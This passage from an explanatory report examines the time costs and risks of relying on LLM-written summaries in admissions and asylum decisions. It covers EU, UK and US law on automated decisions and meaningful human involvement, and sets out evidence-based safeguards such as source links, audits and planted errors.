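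Checking the seven statements in Carla Dunn's summary by following their links would take 2.75 minutes. The summary omits the illness described in the teacher's letter. The link for her falling grades would lead to the transcript, so the officer could follow every link without opening that letter. To find the omission unaided, the officer has to read the whole file after the summary, which takes *s* + *R*, a minute longer than reading the file alone.

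Published time savings often leave out the time needed to check the output. Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation*, used ChatGPT to score 88 letters for residents in obstetrics and gynaecology. People using the same scoring guide took 12.6 minutes per letter at first and 7.2 with practice, while ChatGPT took 45 seconds, including the time to paste in the text. Compared with practised scorers, ChatGPT saved 6.45 minutes per letter, or about nine and a half hours for all 88, before anyone checks a score. The researchers don't report how long checking would take. Their prompt told ChatGPT to write out every sentence of the letter and explain whether it met the criteria, so anyone checking the full output would have to read the whole letter as well as ChatGPT's explanations.

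The same study shows that careful human readers can disagree. When the scoring guide's developers tested it, agreement between human raters was 0.82 for set phrases such as "highest recommendation", but only 0.28 for the applicant's abilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two officers who each spend a minute checking a summary's claim that an applicant is resilient may therefore reach different answers.

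### Purdue's four hours

The most detailed account of this kind of checking in a real selection process comes from the Purdue research programme, which selects undergraduates for summer projects. The LLM scored the statements and briefly described the evidence for each score, and the coordinator could check these descriptions much like a summary.

About 3,000 students applied for 2026. Aggarwal and colleagues first removed everyone who failed fixed criteria, such as a grade average of at least 3.2 and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words, which left about 1,200. GPT-5.2 then gave each statement a score from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including initiative and problem-solving. The prompt required positive and negative points, and short quotations from the statement, for every score. The coordinator had scored about nine sample statements to calibrate the model. The full run took 4.6 hours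 overnight and cost $25.

The coordinator's four-hour review replaced several weeks of recruiting and training human graders and reconciling their scores. Those weeks are calendar time rather than hours worked, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Reading all 1,200 statements once at 250 words a minute would take between 40 and 160 hours, depending on their length. By this estimate, the review took at most a tenth as long.

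The average of 12 seconds per applicant, or two seconds for each of the six scores, assumes that the coordinator opened all 1,200. The coordinator probably spent more time on some applicants than on others. A minute on each of the 200 highest scorers would have left only 2.4 seconds for each of the other 1,000.

Aggarwal and colleagues call the quotations the most valuable design choice for human review, because they replaced rereading with a quick check of cited evidence. This made *c* in the formula much smaller. A source link helps most when the statement beside it is concrete, and the researchers also rewrote the scoring guide to make checking easier. An older version included "contagious enthusiasm", while the new criteria cover things a reader can point to, such as having applied for opportunities through a competitive process.

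A quotation can't prove that a statement leaves something out. An applicant scores 0 for learning from experience if the statement doesn't mention a challenge, and the coordinator would have to read the whole statement to confirm that score. A wrong zero would also move the applicant towards the end of the review, so an applicant whose hardship the LLM overlooked would be among the least likely to get a full reading.

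The researchers acknowledge that they compared the model's scores with human scores without formally measuring agreement. The final selection also used other criteria, so they can't isolate the tool's effect on who got a place. The time saving is convincing, but they don't estimate how many strong applicants the faster process missed.

The four hours also exclude writing the scoring guide, testing prompts and scoring the samples, and the researchers had to revisit the samples when they changed models. A hypothetical 40 hours of this work would add two minutes per applicant for Purdue's 1,200 applicants, but only about one second per file for Irvine's 123,458 files. A small residency programme could easily spend more time setting up a tool than it saves in its first season.

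### Where the saved minutes go

An office can use the saved time to read difficult files more closely, or it can give each officer more files. Paired reading, an earlier way of saving time, shows how easily officers can end up with more files. In the year Rice began using it, applications rose by about 16%, and Romero da Silva said that without the new method "we'd still be reading applications right now". The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Admissions office changes method of reviewing applications* (2016) reports that deans at Swarthmore expected paired reading to bring better decisions, less stress and more time for recruiting. Some people worried that spending so much less time on each application would weaken holistic review.

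A higher quota would leave officers less time to check AI summaries. An officer who needs 4.75 minutes per file can finish about 12 an hour instead of five. If her office raises the quota to 20 an hour, she has three minutes for each. After a minute with the summary, she has time to check eight of its 15 statements. Even a quota of 12 leaves almost no spare time, so she falls two files behind whenever she has to read a whole file because of a doubtful statement.

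False alarms take up time as well. If software flags a share *q* of the summaries as possibly incomplete, and the officer reads the full file each time, the average becomes

$$s + nc + qR$$

In the earlier example of 10,000 summaries, the omission checks tested on clinical notes gave a *q* of about 9% to 56%. The average time rises from 4.75 minutes to about 5.9 at 9% and about 11.5 at 56%, and the latter is hardly better than reading every file without a summary.

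A flag takes much less time to investigate if it names the missing fact, because the officer can go to one passage and decide whether the fact matters. That might take a minute instead of 12, so an office could save money overall by paying more for a check that identifies the omission. But finding one missing fact quickly doesn't rule out others, and an officer who has investigated a dozen false alarms in a row may start to dismiss flags.

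### Reading the summary second

A summary can still save time if the officer reads the file first. Admissions offices have long used human summaries this way. At UNC, the first reader's comment is meant to summarise the application and explain the recommendation to any second reader. In Dartmouth's admissions podcast (*Admissions Beat S5E7 Transcript*), the first reading involves distilling the file into its parts and mapping it. An LLM could draft such a summary for the officer to correct while the file is fresh in her mind.

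A summary that must be checked against the file saves no time on the first reading. It can save time later, for instance when a committee discusses the applicant three weeks afterwards and the officer needs a reminder. If rereading the file would take 12 minutes and reading the summary takes one, the summary saves 11 minutes each time. If correcting the draft took two minutes, it would save time overall once officers had to return to more than about 18% of files (2/11). That threshold would be lower if the draft also replaced a comment that the officer would otherwise have written from scratch.

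Like the fellowship director who read each application before checking its summary, the officer is also in a good position to notice what the draft leaves out. The draft may still influence her, as negative summaries influenced shoppers even when they read the reviews first.

Only someone who has read the file gets this advantage. A committee member who hasn't read it forms a first impression from the summary, and the accuracy of that impression depends on how carefully a colleague corrected the text. Summaries written by people carry this risk too. UNC's second readers approved the first reader's decision in the vast majority of cases, possibly as many as 99%, according to testimony cited by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina. The first readers may have been right, but agreement that high would also be likely if the second readers relied heavily on the first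 readers' comments.

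## What does the law require of the human who decides?

Under European and British law, a summary can become part of the decision if an officer relies on it so heavily that she no longer really decides for herself. It is only an aid if she reads the applicant's file and is free to disagree with the summary. But if she rejects an applicant after only glancing at the summary, a regulator could treat the rejection as automated, even though she entered it herself. Most American colleges face no comparable rule. No court seems to have ruled on an LLM summary in admissions, so applying the existing rules takes some guesswork.

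### "Solely automated" in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data protection authorities cite university admissions as an example of a decision with a significant effect. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions to the restriction: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law.

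In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an office to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a human make the final decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated a score that a bank used in deciding on a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the bank might be unable to explain the score, and the agency could say that it hadn't made the loan decision.

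Unlike a credit score, a prose summary doesn't point to one answer. An officer can read that Carla Dunn's grades fell and still admit her. But an office that triaged files by their summaries alone would be drawing strongly on the summary when it put her file at the bottom of the pile. The court's reasoning could well apply to that triage, especially if the summary came with a score like Alex Rivera's 85.

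*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber. Uber had built its own system, but *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the duty doesn't depend on who developed the software. A university that bought its summaries from a vendor would probably still be responsible for how its officers used them.

### The AI Act's exception for preparatory work

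The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists by purpose in its Annex III. The education entry includes systems for determining admission. The asylum entry is wider, because it covers systems that assist authorities in examining claims. An admissions vendor can therefore argue that its summary determines nothing, while a vendor of asylum summaries in the EU has no such argument. (The British tool is outside the Act.)

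A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) sets out four ways to qualify. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
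- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The exception is easy to apply to extraction. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception, and the Commission gives the example of an "admissions data organiser" on its AI Act help site. This tool pulls information from résumés, cover letters and transcripts into a structured format, sorts applications into categories such as undergraduate or international, and flags duplicates. Its work can count as a narrow procedural task if it takes no decision on admission.

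A prose summary would have to qualify as a preparatory task. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe such tasks, including indexing, searching and translation, as having very little impact on the assessment that follows. A summary that an officer reads instead of the file can have a much larger impact. Software that polished an officer's own comment after she had read the file would fit the exception better, because it would improve work she had already completed.

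A system that profiles people can never use the exception. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's performance, economic situation or behaviour. Copying Rivera's working hours from the CV is probably not profiling, but inferring financial need from them, as the AAMC's sample summary does, fits the definition closely. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose, so a vendor probably couldn't exempt a summary that its own scoring tool relied on.

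The table applies these tests to five kinds of tool. Only the entry for copying grades has a close match in the Commission's examples.

| What the tool does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Copies grades into fixed fields | Exempt |
| Finds passages in the file and links to them | Probably exempt |
| Writes a neutral summary for an officer who also reads the file | Arguable |
| Writes a summary that officers use alone for triage | Probably high-risk |
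| Infers traits or adds a score | High-risk, because it profiles |

A vendor that claims the exception has to document its reasoning and register the system in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits and override its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information for human decisions. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the article sets no minimum time for reading an applicant's file. Other articles require the institution to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that it uses the system.

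These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Most students applying for entry in autumn 2027 will have their decisions before then.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards.

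The British text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) as amended, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions, such as explicit consent, apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including data about health, ethnicity and religion. Personal essays often contain such data, so a British university would find it hard to let software alone reject applicants based on their essays.

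The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains "meaningful" in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. She should also consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. She has to do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how she was involved. The guidance says that an effect on access to education can make a decision significant.

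The ICO seems to have had scores in mind more than summaries. It wants the reviewer to consider the data "on which the decision was based". If Carla's officer decided from the summary, that data would arguably include only what the summary contained. The officer could consider all of it carefully and still not know about the illness. A sensible regulator would probably expect her to open the file, but this isn't in the draft.

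The closest official finding on triage comes from recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that managers often didn't look properly at low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager could see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. He looked mainly at the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made them and had access to the full answers.

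An admissions office could easily end up doing the same thing. Suppose its officers open an applicant's file only when the summary looks promising, and reject everyone else on the summary alone. The successful applicants would get a human decision, but many of the others would arguably get an automated one. The coordinator at Purdue, which isn't subject to British law, averaged 12 seconds per applicant. Under the ICO's approach, that average would matter less than the time spent on applicants at the bottom of the list.

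The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Even when a human decides, other data protection duties apply, including accuracy and transparency.

### The legal opinion on asylum summaries

The opinion for the Open Rights Group on the Home Office's tool gives the most detailed legal argument about a summary that officially only assists the decision-maker. Its three barristers accept that, as far as they can tell, caseworkers are not handing the decision to software. They see no legal problem if a caseworker uses the summary and also properly considers the whole transcript. But they doubt this happens, because the tool would save little or no time if caseworkers had to read everything to confirm the summary.

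This is a good argument, but it leaves out the possibility that a summary helps a reader get through all of a 50-page transcript faster by telling her what to expect. The pilots' average saving of 23 minutes could come from faster reading, less reading or both.

The barristers' main objections concern the consequences if caseworkers do rely on the summary:

- **Filtered information.** The duty to consider everything material is the caseworker's own, so it isn't enough that the model processed a fact and then left it out.
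- **Duty to investigate.** Public bodies must make reasonable inquiries before they act, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty. The barristers think it is especially strict here. It would require the Home Office to measure the tool's accuracy, its effect on decisions and its biases, to consider alternatives, and to keep monitoring after launch.
- **Undisclosed use.** Claimants should know about the summary and receive a copy. The barristers think that keeping it from them is likely to be unlawful.

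The government answers the first objection by citing its rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence. According to Norris, quality assessors also check whether the caseworker considered every document supporting a claim, though they can't easily tell from a written decision how much of the transcript the caseworker read. The Home Office also gives the rule as its reason for not telling claimants about the summaries. In a reply to a freedom of information request, which the opinion quotes, it calls the summary an additional aid that doesn't replace review of the full transcript.

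On the duty to investigate, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had assessed the tool's effects on equality and data protection before the pilots. He said the department intended to publish an updated equality assessment once its two asylum tools were operational. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that the Home Office had released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments and that claimants were still not told about the summaries.

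The same investigation found that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in samples was higher than in the pilots. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between about 17% and 28%. The pilots had a rejection rate of 9%, but the Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so a failure may not mean the same as a rejection in the pilots. These figures are still better evidence than the pilots of how the tool performs in use, and they greatly strengthen the case for the duty to investigate. They also show that the Home Office didn't stop checking altogether.

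A Home Office spokesperson said the department regularly monitors its asylum tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics.

The opinion is legal advice that a campaign group commissioned, so a court might disagree with it. Some of its arguments also depend on the danger a refused claimant faces, and a judge would be unlikely to hold a university to the same standard. The data protection arguments apply better to admissions, because an applicant's right to accurate personal data doesn't depend on how dangerous a refusal would be.

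### American colleges

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets students inspect their education records and ask for corrections, but someone who has never attended a college has no FERPA rights there. A rejected applicant therefore can't use FERPA to see a summary, though a student who enrols can if the college still has the summary. In 2015, Stanford students used this right to read admissions officers' comments on their own applications.

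FERPA also limits what colleges and schools may do with the records of their current students. The AAMC advises people who write recommendation letters to enter applicants' data only into AI tools that their institution has approved and that comply with privacy rules such as FERPA.

Civil rights law applies directly to admissions, whether a person or a program writes the summary. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin at colleges that receive federal money. Title IX does the same for sex but exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges. Neither law requires an admissions officer to read the file. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, which would be hard to prove if a model left more out of some groups' summaries.

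Summaries also create a problem under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions. Colleges may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected her life, if they tie it to a quality such as courage or leadership. A summary that reduced such an essay to the applicant's race would leave out the experience that the college may consider and mention only her race, which it mustn't reward.

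California's privacy regulator has gone furthest in defining the human's role. Its rules on automated decision technology expressly cover admission to academic programmes. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This seems to rule out deciding from a summary alone. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But the underlying law applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it doesn't bind the University of California, Stanford or most other colleges in the state.

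Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader. It covered decisions on education enrolment when AI output assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. A summary that left out Carla's illness could meet that test even if an officer made the final choice. The law gave people notice, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal with human review where feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they revisited the subject. The original text is therefore useful for how it defines assistance, but not as a guide to a college's present duties.

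Guidance from professional bodies fills some of the gap but has no legal force. The AAMC states that AI can support but not replace the people who decide, in principles for AI in selection that seven specialists in data science, organisational psychology and residency selection drafted for it in 2024. The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) added AI to its ethics guide in 2025 and asks colleges to use AI with transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity. A college could endorse the guidance from both bodies and still let its officers decide from summaries, because neither body can make the college show how much of each file the officers read.

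### What applicants can see, correct and appeal

| Person | See the summary | Correct it | Challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in the EU | On request, as personal data | Yes, if inaccurate or incomplete | Human review if solely automated; an explanation from December 2027 if the system is high-risk |
| Applicant in the UK | On request, with exemptions | Yes, if inaccurate or incomplete | Human review if solely automated; otherwise mainly the university's own procedure |
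| Asylum claimant in the UK | Not in practice | Can correct the interview record, but not the summary | Usually an appeal to a tribunal |
| Rejected applicant in the US | No general right | No general right | The college's own procedure, or a discrimination complaint |
| Enrolled student in the US | Yes, if the college kept it | Can request an amendment | FERPA gives no appeal against the decision |

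The European and British right to have incomplete data completed could matter more to Carla than the right to correct errors, because everything in her summary is true except the word "founded". She could argue that, since the office uses the summary to judge her, a record of her falling grades is incomplete without her illness and recovery. The office might reply that every summary is incomplete, and it isn't clear who would win.

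She would also have to know that a summary existed. A general privacy notice may not mention it, and an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for personal data. By then, the place may have gone to someone else. In Britain, the organisation could also withhold the teacher's letter under an exemption for confidential references. She might then receive a summary that omitted the illness but be unable to find out that her teacher had explained it.

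## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Source links have the best evidence behind them, but only for catching false statements, and only if they show the officer the original passage instead of an LLM's account of it. Reading the whole file before opening the summary is still the safest way to find omissions. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of these safeguards in an admissions office, so the evidence comes from other fields.

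### Source links

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an officer checking a summary. The researchers asked 162 Americans to mark AI-generated answers right or wrong. The answers were to five questions about each of three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to invent plausible errors. A button beside each answer opened a different aid for each group: the full article, the three paragraphs that a keyword search matched most closely to the answer, or an LLM's explanation of the answer.

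| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates that follow from the accuracy *a* and the acceptance rate *r*. Both include the right answers that people accepted, but accuracy adds the wrong answers they caught, while acceptance adds the wrong answers they missed. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of errors caught is

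$$\frac{a - r + 0.3}{0.6}$$

People who saw an LLM explanation caught about half as many errors as people who saw passages. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because they accepted nearly every answer and most answers were right. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored 95% and the passage group 84%. An office that measured only overall accuracy would then choose the aid that led people to miss the most errors.

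The passage group rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs they saw didn't always contain the proof and they couldn't open the full article. An admissions officer can open the applicant's file, so doubting a correct summary would take her some time but needn't lead to a mistake.

The AAMC's sample summary gives a location for each item and a line of reasoning. On this evidence, an office should keep the location, show the passage and leave out the reasoning. The LLM in the experiment had instructions to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

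The choice of aid did not clearly affect accuracy on short answers such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations, and possibly better than those with passages. The participants were not professional checkers, and some errors were obvious, such as "Alberta" instead of "Scotland". Few people would catch 81% of errors as small as writing "founded" instead of "co-founded".

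Links can also be false. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of extracted data and asked an LLM to check it. The LLM approved 40 cells whose contents were in the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them. It also gave page numbers for two of the four random passages the researchers had inserted. An office can easily prevent this by having an ordinary program confirm that each quotation appears word for word at the cited place. The officer still has to judge whether the quotation supports the statement, and *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation doesn't show which statements are most likely to be wrong.

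According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone added a link for every fact after summaries edited by its residents turned out to contain errors. NYU Langone has not reported whether the links help.

Links to the source don't cover facts that a summary leaves out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that also lists claims in the source that the LLM's answer omitted. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two LLM-written texts, one with this interface and one with ordinary links. With the new interface, their trust in the LLM fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they changed no more of the text and found the interface harder to use. The study measured how much they edited, not how many errors they fixed, so the edits could have been better without being longer. Still, an admissions officer with hundreds of files is unlikely to work through a long list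 of omitted facts if researchers with two texts didn't.

### Fixed fields with "not found" as an answer

A fixed field makes some omissions visible. If Carla Dunn's record had a field for "reason for a change in grades", it would contain either the illness or "not found". An officer who saw "not found" beside falling grades would know to look for the reason. Allowing the model to answer "not found" should also make it less likely to invent a value.

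Two benchmarks named ExtractBench show how to score fields that may be blank. The February 2026 *ExtractBench* counts a missing value as an omission and a value supplied for a blank field as a hallucination. The July 2026 *ExtractBench* gives credit for correctly leaving a field blank. An admissions office should use both rules, because rewarding only correct blanks could favor a model that answers "not found" too often.

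The hard distinction is between "no" and "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had models answer 17 questions about hospital discharge notes with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts. When the prompts led to different answers, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Murin had no human answers to compare them with, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. They suggest that an admissions office should define "no" strictly, so that it covers an applicant who ticked "no" when asked about a disciplinary record but not one whose form lacks that page.

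Fields cost little to run, but they only cover what the office thought to ask about.

### Criteria in the prompt, and a separate check for omissions

The AAMC advises programmes to define their priorities before an LLM summarises anything. NYU Langone did this for its hospital summaries. Its team couldn't find an agreed definition of a good summary, so it spent weeks working one out with senior doctors before writing the prompt. They decided that a summary should be complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content. Reviewers later rated the LLM drafts as more complete than the doctors' own, but nobody compared this prompt with a generic one, so it's unclear how much the discussions helped.

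There is better evidence for a separate check for omissions, although the two methods Fox and colleagues recommend missed most of the omissions planted in clinical notes. The methods flagged somewhat different notes. The cheaper one alone flagged at least one flawed note in 77 of 112 consultations, and the two together did so in 84.

It would be safer for officers who haven't seen the prompt to write the criteria for checking summaries, after reading some complete files. If an office used the same list of criteria for the prompt and the check, any kind of fact missing from that list would be missing from both the summary and the check.

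### Reading the file first, and before any rejection

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI summary swayed shoppers less if they had already read the reviews it summarized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that people overseeing AI record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Reading the application first also gives an admissions officer a chance to notice what the summary omits. In the study by Fox and colleagues, physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, unlike LLM judges, caught omissions about as often as other errors. But they still missed most of both, so reading first doesn't guarantee that an officer will notice an omission.

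Some offices may want to read in full only the files they are about to reject, since this order saves no time on the first reading. At 12 minutes a file, an office with 10,000 files that admits 20% of applicants would still spend 1,600 hours reading 8,000 of them. Reading the other 2,000 takes only 400 more hours, and the office then doesn't have to guess from summaries who is likely to be rejected.

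No experiment seems to have tested requiring someone to read the full file before any rejection. Cortex, the nearest example in use, blocks automatic rejection based on extracted grades. According to Thalamus, it also displays a reminder to check the transcript, but a hurried reviewer can ignore the reminder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring people to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with a machine, and auditing a sample of the agreements. An officer's reasons are better evidence that she read a document than a log showing only that she opened it.

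### Letting applicants correct their data

Medical schools have a precedent for letting applicants check their own data. Students at the University of California, San Francisco can correct factual errors in their performance evaluation before it goes to residency programmes, according to UCSF's *Medical Student Performance Evaluation*. Thalamus promised a similar step for Cortex, but it isn't clear whether applicants can use it yet.

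Applicants have little reason to report errors in their favour, so the corrected data would probably be slightly too flattering overall. Some applicants won't respond, and those with jobs or care duties may have the least time to. An office could limit corrections to fixed fields and ask for the page that proves each one. If applicants could edit prose summaries, many would probably turn them into second personal statements.

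### Planting known errors

An admissions office can measure how many errors its officers catch by planting errors in some of the summaries they review. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist, which can confirm that there is a reviewer but not that the reviewer notices errors.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. They didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An office should therefore record both whether an officer reported a planted error and whether the error changed her recommendation.

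Planted errors may also make people better at finding real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports have long projected images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners practice and feedback and lets managers measure their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays had a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. Mixing in 50 extra displays known to contain a T helped students find more of the real Ts without more false alarms.

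When the students had to look for both T and O, planting letters helped them mainly with the letter that the researchers planted more often. If the same is true of reading, planting only wrong grades would train admissions officers to check numbers but might not help them notice missing explanations, so an office should plant omissions too. Searching for letters is very different from reading applications, so this result is a reason to try planted errors but doesn't prove that they would work.

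The main danger is that a planted error could affect a real applicant. Using copies of last year's files with the names and dates changed avoids this. The test also needs enough planted errors. If officers catch 22 of 50, the true rate could be from about 31% to 58%. That range is useful for assessing the office as a whole, but a few errors per officer are far too few to rank individuals.

### How many summaries to audit

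In an audit, someone reads a random sample of complete files and compares each with its summary. Suppose the office checks *n* summaries and finds no serious error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a random sample of n summaries contains no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 summaries the bound is 1%, so an office with 10,000 files could still have up to about 100 seriously flawed summaries. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to 1.6%, three errors to 2.6% and ten to 5.6%.

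The rule assumes that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, an audit of 300 summaries that finds none gives an upper bound of 2% on the serious error rate. An office that finds no errors should first suspect that its auditors missed some, given that specialists rejected 9% of the summaries in the Home Office's pilots. The office also has to define "serious" before the audit starts, for example as any error or omission that could change an officer's recommendation.

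A good overall result can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 applicants have foreign transcripts, and 10% of their summaries are seriously wrong but none of the others are. The overall error rate is only 0.6%, and a random sample of 300 has a 16% chance of containing none of the 60 bad summaries. The sample would include about 18 applicants with foreign transcripts, and finding no serious errors in 18 summaries shows only that the group's error rate is probably below 15%. A separate sample of 100 from this group would almost certainly reveal the problem. If that sample had no serious errors, the group's error rate would probably be below about 3%.

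Some groups might need their own sample, such as applicants with poor scans, translated letters or unusually long files. Thalamus checked a sample of transcripts from each medical school by hand, which is a sensible way to find errors caused by one school's layout.

An audit also applies only to the model and prompt that produced the summaries. When Murin switched between a small and a larger version of GPT-5.4 without changing the prompt, the main reason recorded for a patient's hospital stay changed in 46% to 48% of notes. Rewording the prompt for the larger model changed it in only about 12%. These changes could be improvements, but an office can't tell from an old audit. Cortex moved from GPT-4o-mini to what Thalamus calls GPT-5o-mini for the 2026 season, and an office could easily miss such a change in a product it buys. The office's contract should require notice of these changes so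 that the office can repeat the audit before officers see the new output.

### Leaving essays and letters alone

An office could use an LLM only to extract grades and dates, and leave essays and letters to human readers. This makes the most sense when the texts are as short as British personal statements, because summarizing them saves very little time. In a letter, the exact wording often shows how enthusiastic the teacher is, and the most important point may appear in only one sentence. If a summary left that sentence out, the best omission checks would probably miss the omission more often than not.

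The main argument against this view is that hurried officers miss things that a summary might mention. But software can also help by highlighting passages about illness, work or care duties in the original text, which is similar to the passage retrieval that Irons and colleagues tested. Highlighting can miss passages too, but the officer still has the full letter, whereas a summary can look complete when it isn't. Highlighting seems the better place to start for files with a few pages of prose. Summaries are more useful for very long texts, such as asylum interviews.

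### A procedure for 10,000 files

An office that still wants summaries could combine the safeguards as follows. The hours listed are in addition to the 2,000 hours needed to read every file for 12 minutes.

| Step | What supports it | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria, the fixed fields and a separate list for the omission check | Deployment at NYU Langone; reasoning for the separate list | 40 |
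| Audit 300 random files from last year, plus 100 from each of two high-risk groups | Reasoning (statistics) | 142 |
| Let applicants correct their extracted fields | Deployment, but for evaluations written by people | 42 |
| Have an officer read the whole file and record a rating, then correct the summary using linked passages | Experiments with shoppers and article readers | 333 |
| Run the omission check and look up each fact it reports missing | Experiments on clinical notes | 52 |
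| Give the committee the corrected summary, but reject nobody whose file an officer hasn't read in full | Reasoning | 0 |
| Mix in 100 altered files from last year, with both false statements and omissions | Experiments on letter search and video ratings; deployment in airports | 23 |

The estimates assume 17 minutes to audit a file, five minutes to handle each of 500 corrections from applicants, two minutes to correct a summary and one minute to look up a missing fact. They use the higher flag rate from real clinical notes, at which the longer omission check would flag about 3,100 summaries. The office would also pay about $4,500 for that check and spend another 142 hours on auditing whenever the model or prompt changed.

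The total is about 630 hours. If a corrected summary saves 11 minutes each time someone would otherwise reread a file, officers would have to return to about 3,450 files before the office saved any time. An office whose committee discusses 4,000 applicants would save about 100 hours, while one that discusses 1,000 would lose about 450 and would do better without the summaries.
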